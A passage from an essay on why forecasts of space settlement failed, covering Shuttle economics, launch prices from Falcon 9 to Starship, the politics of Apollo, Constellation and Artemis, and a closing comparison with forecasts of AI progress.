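The cap also affected the choice of metal. NASA's designers had favoured titanium for the orbiter because it stays strong up to about 340 °C, compared with about 150 °C for aluminium. A titanium orbiter would have needed less protection from re-entry heat and less work between flights. But its structure could cost three times as much to build, and under the cap NASA chose aluminium.

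In December 1971 NASA (1971) told the budget office that a full-size shuttle was still the "best buy", but offered a smaller one because money was short. George Shultz, who ran the budget office, chose the full-size one, and Nixon approved the project in January 1972. According to its booklet *Space Shuttle*, NASA then expected to develop it for $5.5 billion and have it in service before 1980.

The budget office may not deserve all the blame for what followed. Nobody had flown anything like the booster NASA gave up, which would have been larger than a Boeing 747. One company's version had twelve rocket engines and twelve jet engines. The estimate of $4.6 million a flight came from the same companies and methods as the estimate of $9.3 million, and might have been just as wrong. Grumman calculated that an expendable hydrogen tank would slightly reduce the cost of each flight, because it made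 the rest of the vehicle smaller.

### Why it never worked like an airline

NASA hoped to launch each orbiter again about two weeks after it landed. The shortest gap it achieved between launches of the same orbiter was 54 days, with Atlantis in 1985.

For much of the Shuttle programme, technicians removed all three main engines for inspection after each flight, though the engines had run for only about eight and a half minutes. An airliner's engines can run for thousands of hours before an overhaul. Technicians also checked the Shuttle's more than 20,000 heat-resistant tiles, many with a unique shape, and replaced the damaged ones. Ships recovered the two solid rockets from the sea, and trains took their casings back to Utah for refilling.

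Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011) reports that the Shuttle programme needed 35,000 people to service and maintain the vehicles. If each cost $100,000 a year in wages and overheads, labour alone would have cost $3.5 billion a year, about three-quarters of NASA's average spending on the Shuttle. With five flights a year, each flight took 7,000 person-years of work.

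Maintenance was expensive partly because a very light vehicle that returns at nearly eight kilometres a second needs careful inspection. Physics did not rule out cheaper maintenance, but NASA was trying to run a regular service with an experimental vehicle. NASA never had the hundreds of uncrewed test flights that might have shown engineers which inspections they could safely skip.

### Who would have paid for people in orbit?

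Satellites had paying customers from the 1960s. Suppose a communications satellite of the 1980s had 24 channels, each leased for $1.5 million a year. It would bring in $36 million a year for perhaps a decade, with no crew to feed or bring home. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, cites an estimate of $613 billion for the world's space economy in 2024. Nearly all of that came from satellites, the equipment people use with them, and government programmes.

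People were much more expensive to keep in space, and it was hard to find work they could do there that anyone would pay for. President Reagan announced a permanent space station in 1984, when NASA expected it to cost about $8 billion. By 1998 Congress's auditors expected the United States to spend about $96 billion on its successor, the International Space Station, including operations and the Shuttle flights to build and supply it. Most buyers of time on the station have been governments. In 2021 NASA raised the price it charged companies for an hour of an astronaut's time from $17,500 to $130,000 to bring it closer to the real cost.

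Scientists mostly did better with robots. Mars Pathfinder landed a small rover in 1997 for under $300 million, less than a third of the average cost of a Shuttle flight, adjusted for inflation. The rover did far less than a geologist on Mars could have done, but sending a geologist would have cost far more.

Astronauts repaired and improved the Hubble Space Telescope on five visits, with great success. But at $1.2 billion a flight, the visits cost about $6 billion, and some astronomers have wondered whether new telescopes would have been a better use of the money.

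#### Factories in orbit

Engineers of the 1970s and 1980s had high hopes for manufacturing without gravity. In orbit, liquids of different densities do not separate and hot fluids do not rise, so some crystals grow more evenly and some mixtures are easier to purify. One product did reach the market in 1985, when the US National Bureau of Standards began selling tiny plastic spheres made aboard the Shuttle. Laboratories used the spheres, which were almost identical in size, to calibrate their instruments.

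The aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas had a more ambitious plan. From 1982 it flew a machine on the Shuttle that used electric fields to separate biological molecules, and company engineer Charles Walker flew with it three times to run it. McDonnell Douglas's partner, Johnson & Johnson, hoped to use the machine to purify a hormone that helps patients make red blood cells. But biologists found that they could produce the hormone on the ground with genetically engineered cells, and Johnson & Johnson dropped out in 1985.

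An orbital factory has to compete with every improvement on Earth, and its product must be valuable enough to cover the cost of the journey. At $1.2 billion for a full load of 24.9 tonnes, the Shuttle cost about $48,000 per kilogram in 2010 dollars. That was more than the average price of gold in 2010, so even gold made from nothing in orbit would not have covered the cost of the trip.

Cheaper launches have revived the idea of manufacturing in orbit, but not the need for workers to live there. The American company Varda grew crystals of an HIV drug in a small uncrewed capsule that returned to Earth in February 2024.

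#### Tourists

Tourists were the only customers who were paying to be in space themselves. Dennis Tito reportedly paid about $20 million for his trip in 2001. By the end of 2009, seven people had bought seats to the station on Russian rockets, and one had gone twice. More would probably have gone if Russia had had more seats to sell, but NASA needed seats for its astronauts as the Shuttle approached retirement.

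The next private visitors to travel to the station on an American spacecraft flew in April 2022, reportedly paying $55 million each. They went with Axiom Space, a Texas company, on a SpaceX rocket. Axiom soon found more customers among governments than among the rich. On its third and fourth flights, everyone except the company's own commander flew for a national or European space programme.

A market for orbital holidays exists, but its customers have been few and very wealthy. The growth that forecasters expected would need far lower fares, and therefore cheaper launches.

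### Launch prices fall at last

If high launch prices were the only thing holding back settlement, lower prices should have started to bring people into space. SpaceX has partly tested this. Since 2015 it has landed the first stage of its Falcon 9 after most flights, and it has flown some of these boosters more than thirty times, but it still loses the second stage on every flight.

The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* puts the price of a Falcon 9 launch at $2,700 to $3,000 per kilogram. That is somewhat low, because it seems to be based on the rocket's full capacity, which SpaceX gives as about 23 tonnes. A Falcon 9 carries only about 17.5 tonnes when it saves enough propellant to land the first stage. At the same launch price, that works out to about $3,500 to $4,000 per kilogram. SpaceX itself pays much less than its customers do. One of its managers said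 in 2020 that a launch cost the company $28 million.

The Falcon Heavy, a larger rocket that first flew in 2018, has the same complication. The often-quoted figure of $1,500 per kilogram comes from dividing SpaceX's advertised price of about $97 million by the rocket's full capacity of 64 tonnes. But carrying the full load requires SpaceX to throw all the boosters away, and in 2018 Musk gave the price of such a flight as $150 million, or about $2,350 per kilogram.

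| Launcher | Cost per kilogram to low Earth orbit | Approximate cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, Mathematica's estimate | $316 (1970 dollars) | $2,000 |
| Delta II, late 1990s | $10,000 (1998 dollars) | $17,000 |
| Shuttle, actual operating cost | $48,000 (2010 dollars) | $67,000 |
| Falcon Heavy, expendable | $2,350 (2018 dollars) | $3,000 |
| Falcon 9, first stage recovered | $3,500–4,000 (2026 dollars) | $3,500–4,000 |
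| Starship, target | $10–100 (2026 dollars) | $10–100 |

The fall in launch prices looks largest when measured against the Shuttle, but the Shuttle also carried a crew and returned cargo to Earth. Compared with the Delta II, an ordinary satellite launcher, prices have fallen about fivefold. Customers in 2026 still pay more per kilogram than Heiss and Morgenstern expected a Shuttle launch to cost in the 1980s.

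#### Satellites came first

SpaceX overcame the problem of high fixed costs by becoming its own largest customer. It launched Falcon 9 about 165 times in 2025, more than NASA's Shuttles flew in thirty years, and roughly three-quarters of those launches carried satellites for Starlink, its internet service. More than 11,000 second-generation Starlink satellites are now in low Earth orbit, according to Dinner's *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (2026). Starlink's revenue comes from customers on Earth, who paid an average of $66 a month in March 2026, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026).

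The Falcon Heavy has had no such customer. It offers a lower price per kilogram than the Falcon 9, but few customers need to launch a 64-tonne payload, and the rocket had flown only eleven times by the end of 2025.

The number of people in space has grown far more slowly than the number of satellites. In 2026 about ten people are usually in orbit, compared with an average of just under two in 2000. Most are government astronauts on the International Space Station or the Chinese space station, both of which governments decided to build before the first Falcon 9 landing.

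This is good evidence that cheaper launches lead to more satellites, but weaker evidence that they would lead to more passengers, because passenger fares have not fallen. Even after adjusting for inflation, the $55 million seat of 2022 cost more than Tito's in 2001. Four such seats come to $220 million, and the rocket accounts for only about a third of that. The rest pays for things like the capsule, training and the stay on the station. Nobody knows yet how many people would go for $1 million.

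### Starship in December 2026

SpaceX is developing Starship to recover both of its stages. Roulette and Wang reported for Reuters in May 2026 that the company had spent more than $15 billion on it. Starship first reached a lasting orbit on its fourteenth test flight, on 28 September 2026, and released 26 Starlink satellites.

The fifteenth flight began on 13 November and released another 26. About 22 and a half hours later, the upper stage returned to Texas, where the launch tower's mechanical arms caught it for the first time. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reports that the booster was also meant to return to the tower but went into the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX had earlier caught three boosters of an older version and flown two of them again. By early December it had not recovered a booster of the current version or flown an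 upper stage twice, and Starship had never carried people.

Starship's target of $10 to $100 per kilogram depends on the flight rate, as the Shuttle's estimates did. The Next Web reports that SpaceX assumes a vehicle costs about $90 million to build and flies 100 times. If each flight carries 100 tonnes, roughly SpaceX's goal, the construction cost is $9 per kilogram launched. If the vehicle flies only ten times, that rises to $90. Neither figure includes propellant, repairs, staff or the launch site. Recovering $15 billion of development costs over 1,000 fully loaded flights would add another $150 per kilogram.

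SpaceX has better grounds for its hopes than NASA had in 1972. It has reused rockets hundreds of times, and it has its own satellites to fill the early flights. But its prospectus puts Starship's delays, launch rate and reusability at the top of its list of risks, according to Via Satellite.

### What price would settlers need?

Supporters of settlement can reply that prices have not yet fallen far enough, and prices are still above the supporters' own figures. O'Neill assumed less than $1,000 per kilogram. The Space Review estimates that a trip to orbit becomes the "vacation of a lifetime" at $75 a pound, or about $165 per kilogram. That price would require an advanced reusable rocket that carried 20 tonnes for $3 million and flew 500 to 1,000 times. In 2016 Musk said that a city on Mars would need a fare of about $200,000, roughly the price of an American house.

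Even at a low price per kilogram, passengers would have to pay to launch their share of the spacecraft as well as their own weight. If the $3 million rocket carried fifty people, with 400 kilograms for each passenger's share of the cabin, air and luggage, a seat would cost $60,000. SpaceX's current capsule weighs about 12.5 tonnes and usually carries four people, or about three tonnes each. At $165 per kilogram, a seat for a few days in orbit would cost about $500,000. A settler would also need somewhere to live and a way to earn money.

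The reply about prices may be right for tourism, since a $60,000 holiday would surely attract more people than a $55 million one. It is less convincing for settlement. Shipping cargo to Antarctica costs a tiny fraction of launching it on a rocket, and the continent has air and water, yet nobody has built a self-supporting town there. A treaty bans mining, which removes one possible reason to try, but few companies had shown much interest before the ban. Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that one award of shares to Musk depends partly on a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. The award gives him a reason to build the colony, but its residents would still need something to sell.

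A small lunar base is different because it needs no customers if a government will pay for it. At the price Mathematica estimated for the Shuttle, launching the 110 tonnes a year needed to supply twelve people without recycling would have cost about $160 million in 2010 dollars. At the Shuttle's actual cost, it would have cost about $5.3 billion, not counting the landers or the base itself. That is only slightly more than NASA spent on the Shuttle in 2004, when it did not fly.

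## Did politics stop it?

The political explanation is that no government wanted a lunar base enough to pay for it every year. The United States went to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union, and once it had won, presidents and Congress saw little reason to keep paying.

### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

The historian John Logsdon made this case in *The Decision to Go to the Moon* (1970) and again in *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon* (2010). On 20 April 1961, eight days after Gagarin's flight, Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". Von Braun, whom Johnson consulted, doubted that the United States could be first with a laboratory in orbit, because the Soviets already had a powerful enough rocket. He thought the chances of winning were much better with a Moon landing, because it required a rocket about ten times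 as powerful as any the Soviets had, and both countries would have to build a new one.

A space station would have been a better start on living in space, but the Americans would probably have lost the race to build one. To meet Kennedy's deadline, NASA decided in 1962 to launch each expedition on a single Saturn V with a small landing craft, and gave up von Braun's idea of putting the Moon ship together in Earth orbit. This saved time, but Apollo left no depot or station behind. Logsdon concludes that Apollo was a dead end for human travel beyond the Earth's neighbourhood.

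Kennedy explained his motive for the Moon landing most bluntly on 21 November 1962, in a meeting he secretly recorded. He and NASA's head, James Webb, were discussing whether about $400 million more would bring the landing forward by six months. Webb would not agree that the landing was NASA's top priority, and argued for a broader effort to lead the world in space. According to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy replied that the Soviet Union had "made this a test of the system" and that NASA's other work could wait. He said he was "not that interested in space" and was ready to spend "reasonable amounts" on it, but that only the hope of beating the Soviets justified spending so much so quickly.

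According to Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo*, Kennedy was referring mainly to the results of space science, not to the importance of the whole programme. That may be right, since Webb had just been defending the scientists. But it does little to weaken Logsdon's argument, because Kennedy immediately gave the race as his reason for the expense.

Kennedy was also willing to call off the race. In Vienna in June 1961, ten days after announcing the goal, he suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that their countries fly a joint mission. Khrushchev was not interested. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* treats the offer as a quiet attempt to back out of the commitment. By September 1963 Kennedy was worrying about the next election, and he told Webb that he did not think the space programme had "much political positives", according to the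 National Coalition for History. In a recording released by the John F. Kennedy Library (2011), Webb predicted that Kennedy would not be sorry. Two days after the conversation, in a speech at the United Nations, Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon.

Khrushchev again showed little enthusiasm for a joint landing, and Kennedy died two months later. Congress disliked the idea too, and barred NASA from spending money on it without congressional consent. Kennedy may have wanted a way out, or only to share the cost. Either way, he was using the Moon to manage relations with Moscow, and a single landing would have been enough for that.

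In September 1969 the Space Task Group acknowledged that this motive had weakened. It told Nixon that "for the short term, the race with the Soviets has been won", and that the country had less need to demonstrate its strength and determination. It still recommended programmes that would cost far more than NASA was spending. The group hoped that lower costs and more challenging missions would win over the critics, but it left Nixon to decide how space ranked against health or education.

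The group also warned that the Soviets might still carry out dramatic missions. In 1971 they launched Salyut 1, the first space station, and Nixon did not answer with a crash programme. In July 1975 the last Apollo capsule to fly docked with a Soviet one so that the two crews could shake hands in orbit.

### What Americans thought of the cost

Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, compiled the surveys and found that NASA's enthusiastic public support in the 1960s, and its later loss, were mostly a myth. Throughout the decade, 45 to 60 per cent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. Pollsters also asked, "Would you favor or oppose US government spending to send astronauts to the Moon?" October 1965 was the only time more than half said they were in favour.

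The table combines Launius's figures with polls reported by Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing*, Gallup, the television station KTVZ and Demo Memo's *(Only) 23% Want to Spend More on Space Exploration* (2019). The 1975 figures come from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll.

| Date | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Should the country spend $40 billion to send a man to the Moon? | 33% | 58% |
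| Summer 1965 | Should space spending rise or fall? | 16% rise | 33% fall |
| About the start of 1969 | Should space spending rise or fall? | 14% rise | 40% fall |
| July 1969 | Was Apollo worth the cost? | 53% | |
| Just after Apollo 11 | Should the country set aside money for a landing on Mars? | 39% | 53% |
| 1970 | Was the Moon landing worth the cost? | 39% | |
| 1975 | Is the country spending too little or too much on space? | 8% too little | 60% too much |
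| 1979 | Was the Moon landing worth the cost? | 41% | |

Poll answers depended heavily on the wording. The 1961 question gave the price as $40 billion, or about $225 a person, well above what Apollo eventually cost. KTVZ reports that in a 2003 poll, support for a new Moon programme was 22 points lower when the question mentioned "spending billions of dollars". Launius also writes that about 80 per cent of the public has favoured the status quo on space funding since 1965, which is hard to reconcile with his other figures.

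Public opinion does not explain when the cuts came. In 1961, just before NASA's budget began its steepest rise, most Americans opposed paying for a Moon landing. Apollo was most popular in July 1969, after the budget had been falling for three years. Kennedy and Johnson had their own reasons to spend more than voters wanted, and few people seem to have cared enough to punish them for it. Nixon faced little public pressure to continue, and even in the week of the first landing he could have read the Mars poll as permission to stop.

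### From the last Saturn V to the Shuttle

The cuts began under Johnson, before the Americans had won the race to the Moon, so the end of the race cannot fully explain them. The war in Vietnam and his anti-poverty programmes were competing for the same money. Webb ended production of the Saturn V in 1968, when the Americans had pulled ahead but no one had yet flown around the Moon.

Nixon made the decline permanent. He liked appearing with astronauts, but he found the Space Task Group's proposals too grandiose and far too expensive, according to NASA's *President Nixon Establishes Space Task Group to Chart Post-Apollo Plans*. In January 1970 the agency cancelled Apollo 20 because it needed the rocket to launch Skylab.

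On 7 March 1970 Nixon published his response to the Space Task Group. He said space spending had to take its "proper place within a rigorous system of national priorities". He wanted exploration to become a normal part of national life, without great leaps on crash timetables. He supported more exploration of the Moon and planets and cheaper ways of working in space. He also said Americans would eventually go to Mars, but he gave no date, and he approved neither a space station nor a base.

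In *After Apollo?* (2015), Logsdon calls this policy the Nixon space doctrine. NASA would now compete for money with every other domestic programme, without the special status it had under Kennedy. This came close to ruling out a lunar base, because its supporters would have to persuade the budget office each year that keeping a few people on the Moon was worth more than other uses of the money.

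Congress was hardly more generous. In April 1970 a House amendment to remove funds for early work on the shuttle and station failed on a tied vote, 53 to 53.

In September 1970 NASA cancelled two more landings, which made Apollo 17 the last. It had already bought the rockets, and parts of them are now on display at its centres in Texas and Florida. In 1971 Nixon considered cancelling Apollo 16 and 17 as well. An explosion had nearly killed the crew of Apollo 13 the year before, and according to Logsdon, Nixon feared that a fatal accident would hurt him in the 1972 election. Caspar Weinberger, the deputy head of the budget office, objected in a memo that more cuts would confirm a growing belief that America's best years were behind it. Nixon wrote on the memo that he agreed.

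National prestige still mattered enough to keep astronauts flying. Nixon approved the Shuttle on 5 January 1972, and Logsdon finds that he also had jobs in mind, especially in California, a state he wanted to win that November. But he approved only the Shuttle, so for years NASA had no station for it to supply. Reagan did not approve one until 1984.

### The Soviet Union gave up too

Soviet leaders did not have to win elections or defend a space budget in public. If American voters and congressional committees had been the main obstacle to a lunar base, the Soviet Union should have found it easier to build one.

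The Soviets did not decide to attempt a Moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy did. In November 1962, when Kennedy was telling Webb about the race, they did not think the Americans were serious about landing.

Asif Siddiqi's history *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) describes how Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet rocket designer, quarrelled over propellants with Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet maker of rocket engines. Korolev turned to a company that had mainly built jet engines for aircraft. Its rocket engines were small, so the first stage of his giant N1 rocket needed thirty. A third designer, Vladimir Chelomei, ran a rival project to fly around the Moon, which divided the money further.

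Korolev died in January 1966. His successors had no test stand big enough for the complete first stage, so they had to test it in flight. All four N1s they launched between February 1969 and November 1972 failed. The second fell back and wrecked its launch pad about two weeks before Apollo 11 took off.

Glushko took over in 1974 and stopped work on the N1, although two more were nearly ready. He had plans for a lunar base, but the government never paid for it. Soviet crews went to space stations instead, and officials denied for years that they had been racing to the Moon.

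The Soviet leaders entered the race to compete with the United States and left it after losing, which fits the political explanation. But their rocket never worked, so nobody can say whether they would have built a base if it had. They also had less money than the Americans and split it among competing teams. The case does show that a government could turn down a lunar base without any pressure from voters.

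### Three attempts to go back

In 1984 Congress created the National Commission on Space to propose long-term goals. The chairman Reagan chose was Thomas Paine, who had run NASA during the first Moon landing, and O'Neill was a member. The commission's report, *Pioneering the Space Frontier* (1986), called for a return to the Moon by 2005 and people on Mars by 2015. The members thought this would cost less than half of one per cent of the country's national income.

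The report came out a few months after the Challenger accident, when NASA could not launch anyone. Reagan had appointed the commission without promising to follow its advice, and he never adopted the report's timetable. Nobody tried to carry out the plan, so its failure shows a lack of political will but is almost no evidence of whether the cost estimate was right or the engineering would have worked.

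On 20 July 1989, the twentieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, President George H. W. Bush committed himself to going back to the Moon "to stay" and then on to Mars. His proposal became the Space Exploration Initiative. NASA spent ninety days planning it, and the estimated cost was about $500 billion over roughly three decades. That averaged more per year than NASA's entire annual budget, then about $11 billion. Congress refused nearly all the money Bush requested to get started.

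Reaching Mars might have cost less than NASA estimated. The agency had included a large reserve for overruns, and had designed the expedition around the big station and large orbiting ships it already wanted. Thor Hogan, in *Mars Wars* (2007), puts much of the blame on poor policymaking, because NASA gave the White House no cheap alternative to consider. Robert Zubrin and David Baker, engineers at the aerospace company Martin Marietta, soon proposed using Martian air to make the fuel for the journey home. Zubrin argued that this would cut the cost to a tenth or less, but nobody has tested the claim with an expedition.

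Bush was also unlucky with his timing. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, the same month NASA finished its study, and the Soviet Union dissolved two years later. No other country was then trying to send people to the Moon.

In January 2004, a year after the Columbia accident, President George W. Bush proposed a return to the Moon by 2020. NASA named the programme Constellation, and Congress endorsed it under both Republican and Democratic majorities. The design was fairly conservative, with a larger version of the Apollo capsule and rockets based on Shuttle parts. But Bush offered only about $1 billion of new money over the first five years and told NASA to take another $11 billion from its existing plans.

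By 2009 Constellation was far behind schedule. A review committee under Norman Augustine, a retired aerospace executive, found that NASA would need about $3 billion more a year for a workable programme beyond low Earth orbit. That was less than a tenth of one per cent of federal spending. President Obama decided in 2010 to end Constellation, on which NASA had spent about $9 billion.

Constellation is better evidence for the political explanation than the other two. NASA had landed people on the Moon before, both parties supported the goal, and the missing $3 billion was small for a government that spent $3.5 trillion a year. Even so, neither Bush nor Obama would pay it. The extra money may only have brought the first landings closer, however, and a permanent base may have needed more. Cost mattered too, but mainly because nobody in power valued the result enough.

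### Artemis and China

The United States is now trying again, this time with a rival. Artemis began in 2017 as a policy of President Trump's first administration, and President Biden continued it. Unlike the plans of both Bushes, it survived a change of party in the White House. It uses the capsule that Congress saved from Constellation and the large new rocket that Congress ordered to launch it. An uncrewed test flew around the Moon in 2022, and four astronauts followed in April 2026.

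NASA originally planned to land people in 2024. Its schedule in late 2026 was:

- **Summer 2027:** Artemis III, a test flight of about two weeks. NASA (2026) plans to keep the four astronauts in low Earth orbit, where they will practise docking with landers built by SpaceX and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company.
- **2028:** Artemis IV, the first landing since 1972, using whichever lander NASA chooses.
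- **By 2032:** a base near the Moon's south pole, with astronauts visiting every six months.
- **By 2036:** a permanent outpost with nuclear power.

When NASA announced the base in March 2026, CBS News' *NASA unveils ambitious $20 billion plan to build moon base* put the cost at $20 billion over seven years, but that covers only the first two of three phases, according to The Fiscal Times' *NASA Plans $30 Billion Moon Base* (2026). Scientific American's *Inside NASA's 'very ambitious' moon base plan* puts the whole plan at $30 billion over 11 years, with 79 launches, 73 landers and four habitat modules. The planned 20-kilowatt reactor would have a fifth of the power NASA was aiming for in 2025.

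The $30 billion price looks low compared with the about $96 billion that auditors expected the United States to spend on the International Space Station, when a dollar bought more. Even if NASA pays separately for the rockets and capsules that carry astronauts, that price leaves little room for the overruns that have been normal in human spaceflight.

The dates are doubtful too. Both landers would probably have to refuel in Earth orbit before taking people to the Moon, and engineers still have to develop the technology. Wendy Whitman Cobb, who teaches strategy at an Air Force school, told Scientific American that a 2028 landing was possible but depended on the companies having a lander ready. John Horack, a professor of aerospace policy at Ohio State University, guaranteed that events would not follow the plan exactly.

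China plans to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030. Fan and Li (2026), in *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*, report that one Long March-10 rocket will launch the lander and another the crew of three, two of whom will land. Engineers have tested the lander's descent and takeoff and the capsule's escape system. In China Military's *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing* (2026), Wang Xiang, the programme's chief designer, said its main advantage was the state's ability to mobilise resources nationwide. He also wanted a long period of surveying before anyone tried to use the Moon's resources.

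American politicians have responded much as Kennedy did. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* justifies NASA's funding partly as a way to "win the race against China to the Moon". NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said in October that the new race would be "much closer than it ever needed to be", according to ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base* (2026). The White House wants Americans to land before the Chinese and before Trump leaves office in January 2029.

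The race has brought in money, though mostly for the Moon. *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (Smith, 2026) reports that Artemis received $7.8 billion in fiscal 2026 and that the administration requested $8.5 billion for 2027. On 23 November the administration asked Congress to include $2 billion for Artemis in the next temporary budget to keep the programme on schedule. Yet it had proposed cutting NASA's total budget from $24.4 billion to $18.8 billion, with science falling to $3.9 billion. Kennedy had likewise told Webb that the science could wait. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026) reports that a House committee and a Senate subcommittee have both rejected the overall cut. Congress had not passed a budget by late November.

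So far, Artemis fits the political explanation well. An American crew has left low Earth orbit again while the United States is competing with China. But the base will need money until at least 2036, after two more presidential elections, and by then one of the two countries will probably have won the race to land a crew. If the winner then loses interest, the base could be cancelled, as Apollo 18 was.

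### If Nixon had funded Option I

If Nixon had chosen Option I in 1969 and later presidents and Congress had kept to it, NASA's budget would have reached $8–10 billion by 1980. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly 3 to 4 per cent of federal spending in 1980, compared with the 0.8 per cent NASA actually received. NASA's share had exceeded 3 per cent before, but only in fiscal years 1964 to 1967, and Option I would have required that share for much longer.

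The Space Task Group expected a base on the lunar surface in 1980, but it would almost certainly have come later even if Nixon had funded it. He did fund the Shuttle, which first flew two years behind schedule. In 1984 Reagan wanted a permanent station within ten years, but its first residents didn't move in until 2000.

More money would not have made the Shuttle much easier to maintain. By Grenning's figures, fuelling and loading a nuclear stage for one trip to lunar orbit would have taken eight Shuttle flights, nearly as many as NASA flew in its best year. One trip a year would have left about 18 tonnes for the surface, enough for six people's supplies and some equipment. Option I might have paid for enough orbiters to double that. But no Shuttle flew for 32 months after the Challenger accident in 1986, and a base that relied on the Shuttle would have had to send its crew home.

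NASA might have done better by keeping the Saturn V. The agency launched four in 1969, and the last Apollo expeditions cost roughly $450 million each, including the spacecraft. Four launches a year, two with crews and two with cargo, would have cost about $1.8 billion, half of what NASA spent in 1970. Once engineers had developed a cargo lander and a shelter, those flights could have supported three or four people. With either rocket, the most likely base in 2000 was a few buried modules with at most a dozen residents.

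It is harder to judge whether anyone would have kept such an outpost open. Zubrin, who later founded the Mars Society, has long argued that the United States could have had people on Mars in the 1980s and chose not to. He has a point about governments, which do maintain outposts that earn nothing, such as the South Pole station. Russia kept crews on Mir through most of the 1990s while its economy was collapsing. Once a station has residents, foreign partners and contractors in many states, closing it is embarrassing and eliminates jobs.

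Others doubt that a democracy would keep paying for a base without some return. Launius concludes from the polls that any new expedition to the Moon will have to serve a larger political, economic or military purpose. Raphael Roettgen, who invests in space companies, told Scientific American that "people need a sustained economic reason to go there". NASA's record partly supports them. In the 1970s, the agency cancelled Moon landings for which it already had the rockets and never launched its second Skylab.

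But the International Space Station has never earned back its cost either, and the United States has funded it for more than 25 years at a small fraction of one per cent of federal spending. Voters and Congress evidently tolerate an outpost at that price. They seem much less likely to have paid 3 or 4 per cent through the deficits of the 1980s and the end of the Cold War. Later presidents would probably have postponed a Mars mission and abandoned the 100-person space base, but might have kept a small crew on the Moon if bringing it home saved little money.

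Congress could have closed even a small lunar base. In June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the space station, before any of it had launched. President Clinton then brought in Russia as a partner, partly to keep its rocket engineers from working for other countries, and the station became easier to defend in Congress. He might have saved a lunar base in the same way, thirty years after Kennedy offered the Soviets a joint expedition to the Moon.

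## What can the failure tell us about forecasts of AI progress?

Several writers have used the failed space forecasts as a warning about AI. In their account, a technology improves very quickly for ten or twenty years, the people who know it best grow confident, and everyone expects the trend to continue. Then progress stops for reasons that few people considered during the boom. If AI follows the same course, people who now expect machines to do almost all human work within a few years are making the same mistake as people who watched the Apollo 11 landing and expected a lunar base by 1980.

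### Who has made the comparison

In a September 2014 talk to web designers, published as Idle Words' *Web Design*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine a Boeing engineer in 1965 trying to picture air travel fifty years later. In that engineer's lifetime, aviation had gone from the first powered flights to the Boeing 707, which crossed the Atlantic at nearly 1,000 kilometres an hour. Cegłowski thought the engineer would have expected Moon bases, perhaps a Mars base, and supersonic travel between any two cities. But the Boeing 787, the most advanced airliner of 2014, flew more slowly than the 707.

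Engineers built supersonic airliners, but Cegłowski argued that air travel stopped getting faster because each increase in speed cost more than the last, and because sonic booms and damage to the ozone layer turned people against the planes. Most of all, existing planes were good enough, since few passengers needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. He thought computing was about to level off in the same way, and predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014.

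That prediction may still come true, but Cegłowski was wrong about AI. He said the state of the art in simulating intelligence was a worm with 302 neurons, and that serious researchers found progress slow and linear. By early 2025 an AI model could answer three-quarters of the questions in a PhD-level science exam, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Cegłowski had been watching attempts to copy brains, while the advances came from training neural networks on huge amounts of text.

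A blog post, *Will The Money People Pull The Plug On The A.I. “Space Race”?* (2025), bases the comparison on funding instead. The writer calls artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, "the Moon city of A.I." and thinks it is generations away. In June 2025 he guessed that investors were losing patience, as the people paying for spaceflight once had, but they put in far more money over the next year.

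*Fifty-Four Years*, an essay on technologies that stopped advancing, calculates that at the pace of progress from Gagarin to Armstrong, people would have reached Mars by 1985. *The Illusion of Constant Acceleration* uses the same period to argue that neither fast nor slow progress is inevitable, which is a warning to pessimists as well as optimists.

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, compared deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to the first powered aircraft. He expected it to transform the world, as aircraft did. But he compared achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no aircraft can do however much engineers improve it. He thought researchers would have to invent something as different from deep learning as a rocket is from an aircraft, and that nobody could yet say how hard that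 would be.

Brooks admits that he held this view before he found the analogy, so the analogy illustrates his view but doesn't support it. The history of flight is less discouraging than he suggests. Engineers were developing rockets while others improved aircraft, and Gagarin reached orbit within 58 years of the first powered flight. A reader of Brooks's blog also pointed out that there are many useful machines between the AI of 2020 and a human mind, and researchers can learn from each one they build, whereas there is almost nothing between the Earth and the Moon.

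Brooks has at least put dates on his forecasts. At the start of 2018 he published a list covering self-driving cars, AI and human space travel, and he has promised to review it every January until 2050. In January 2026 he judged that his forecasts had held up pretty well, and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. This was his own assessment, but few other people in AI or space travel have made their forecasts so easy to check.

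People who take rapid AI progress seriously often reply that the space forecasters were right about technology and wrong only about policy, because engineers could have built the Moon base but governments chose not to. They conclude that AI forecasters should expect the technology to arrive and treat government decisions as the unpredictable part.

This is partly right. By 2000 a rich government could have kept a few people on the Moon, but nobody had shown that a town in orbit could grow its own food. Technology is also hard to forecast separately from policy, because it advances only while somebody pays for it. NASA's nuclear rocket worked well on the test stand, but its development stopped in 1973 when the funding ended.

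### How much one failure can show

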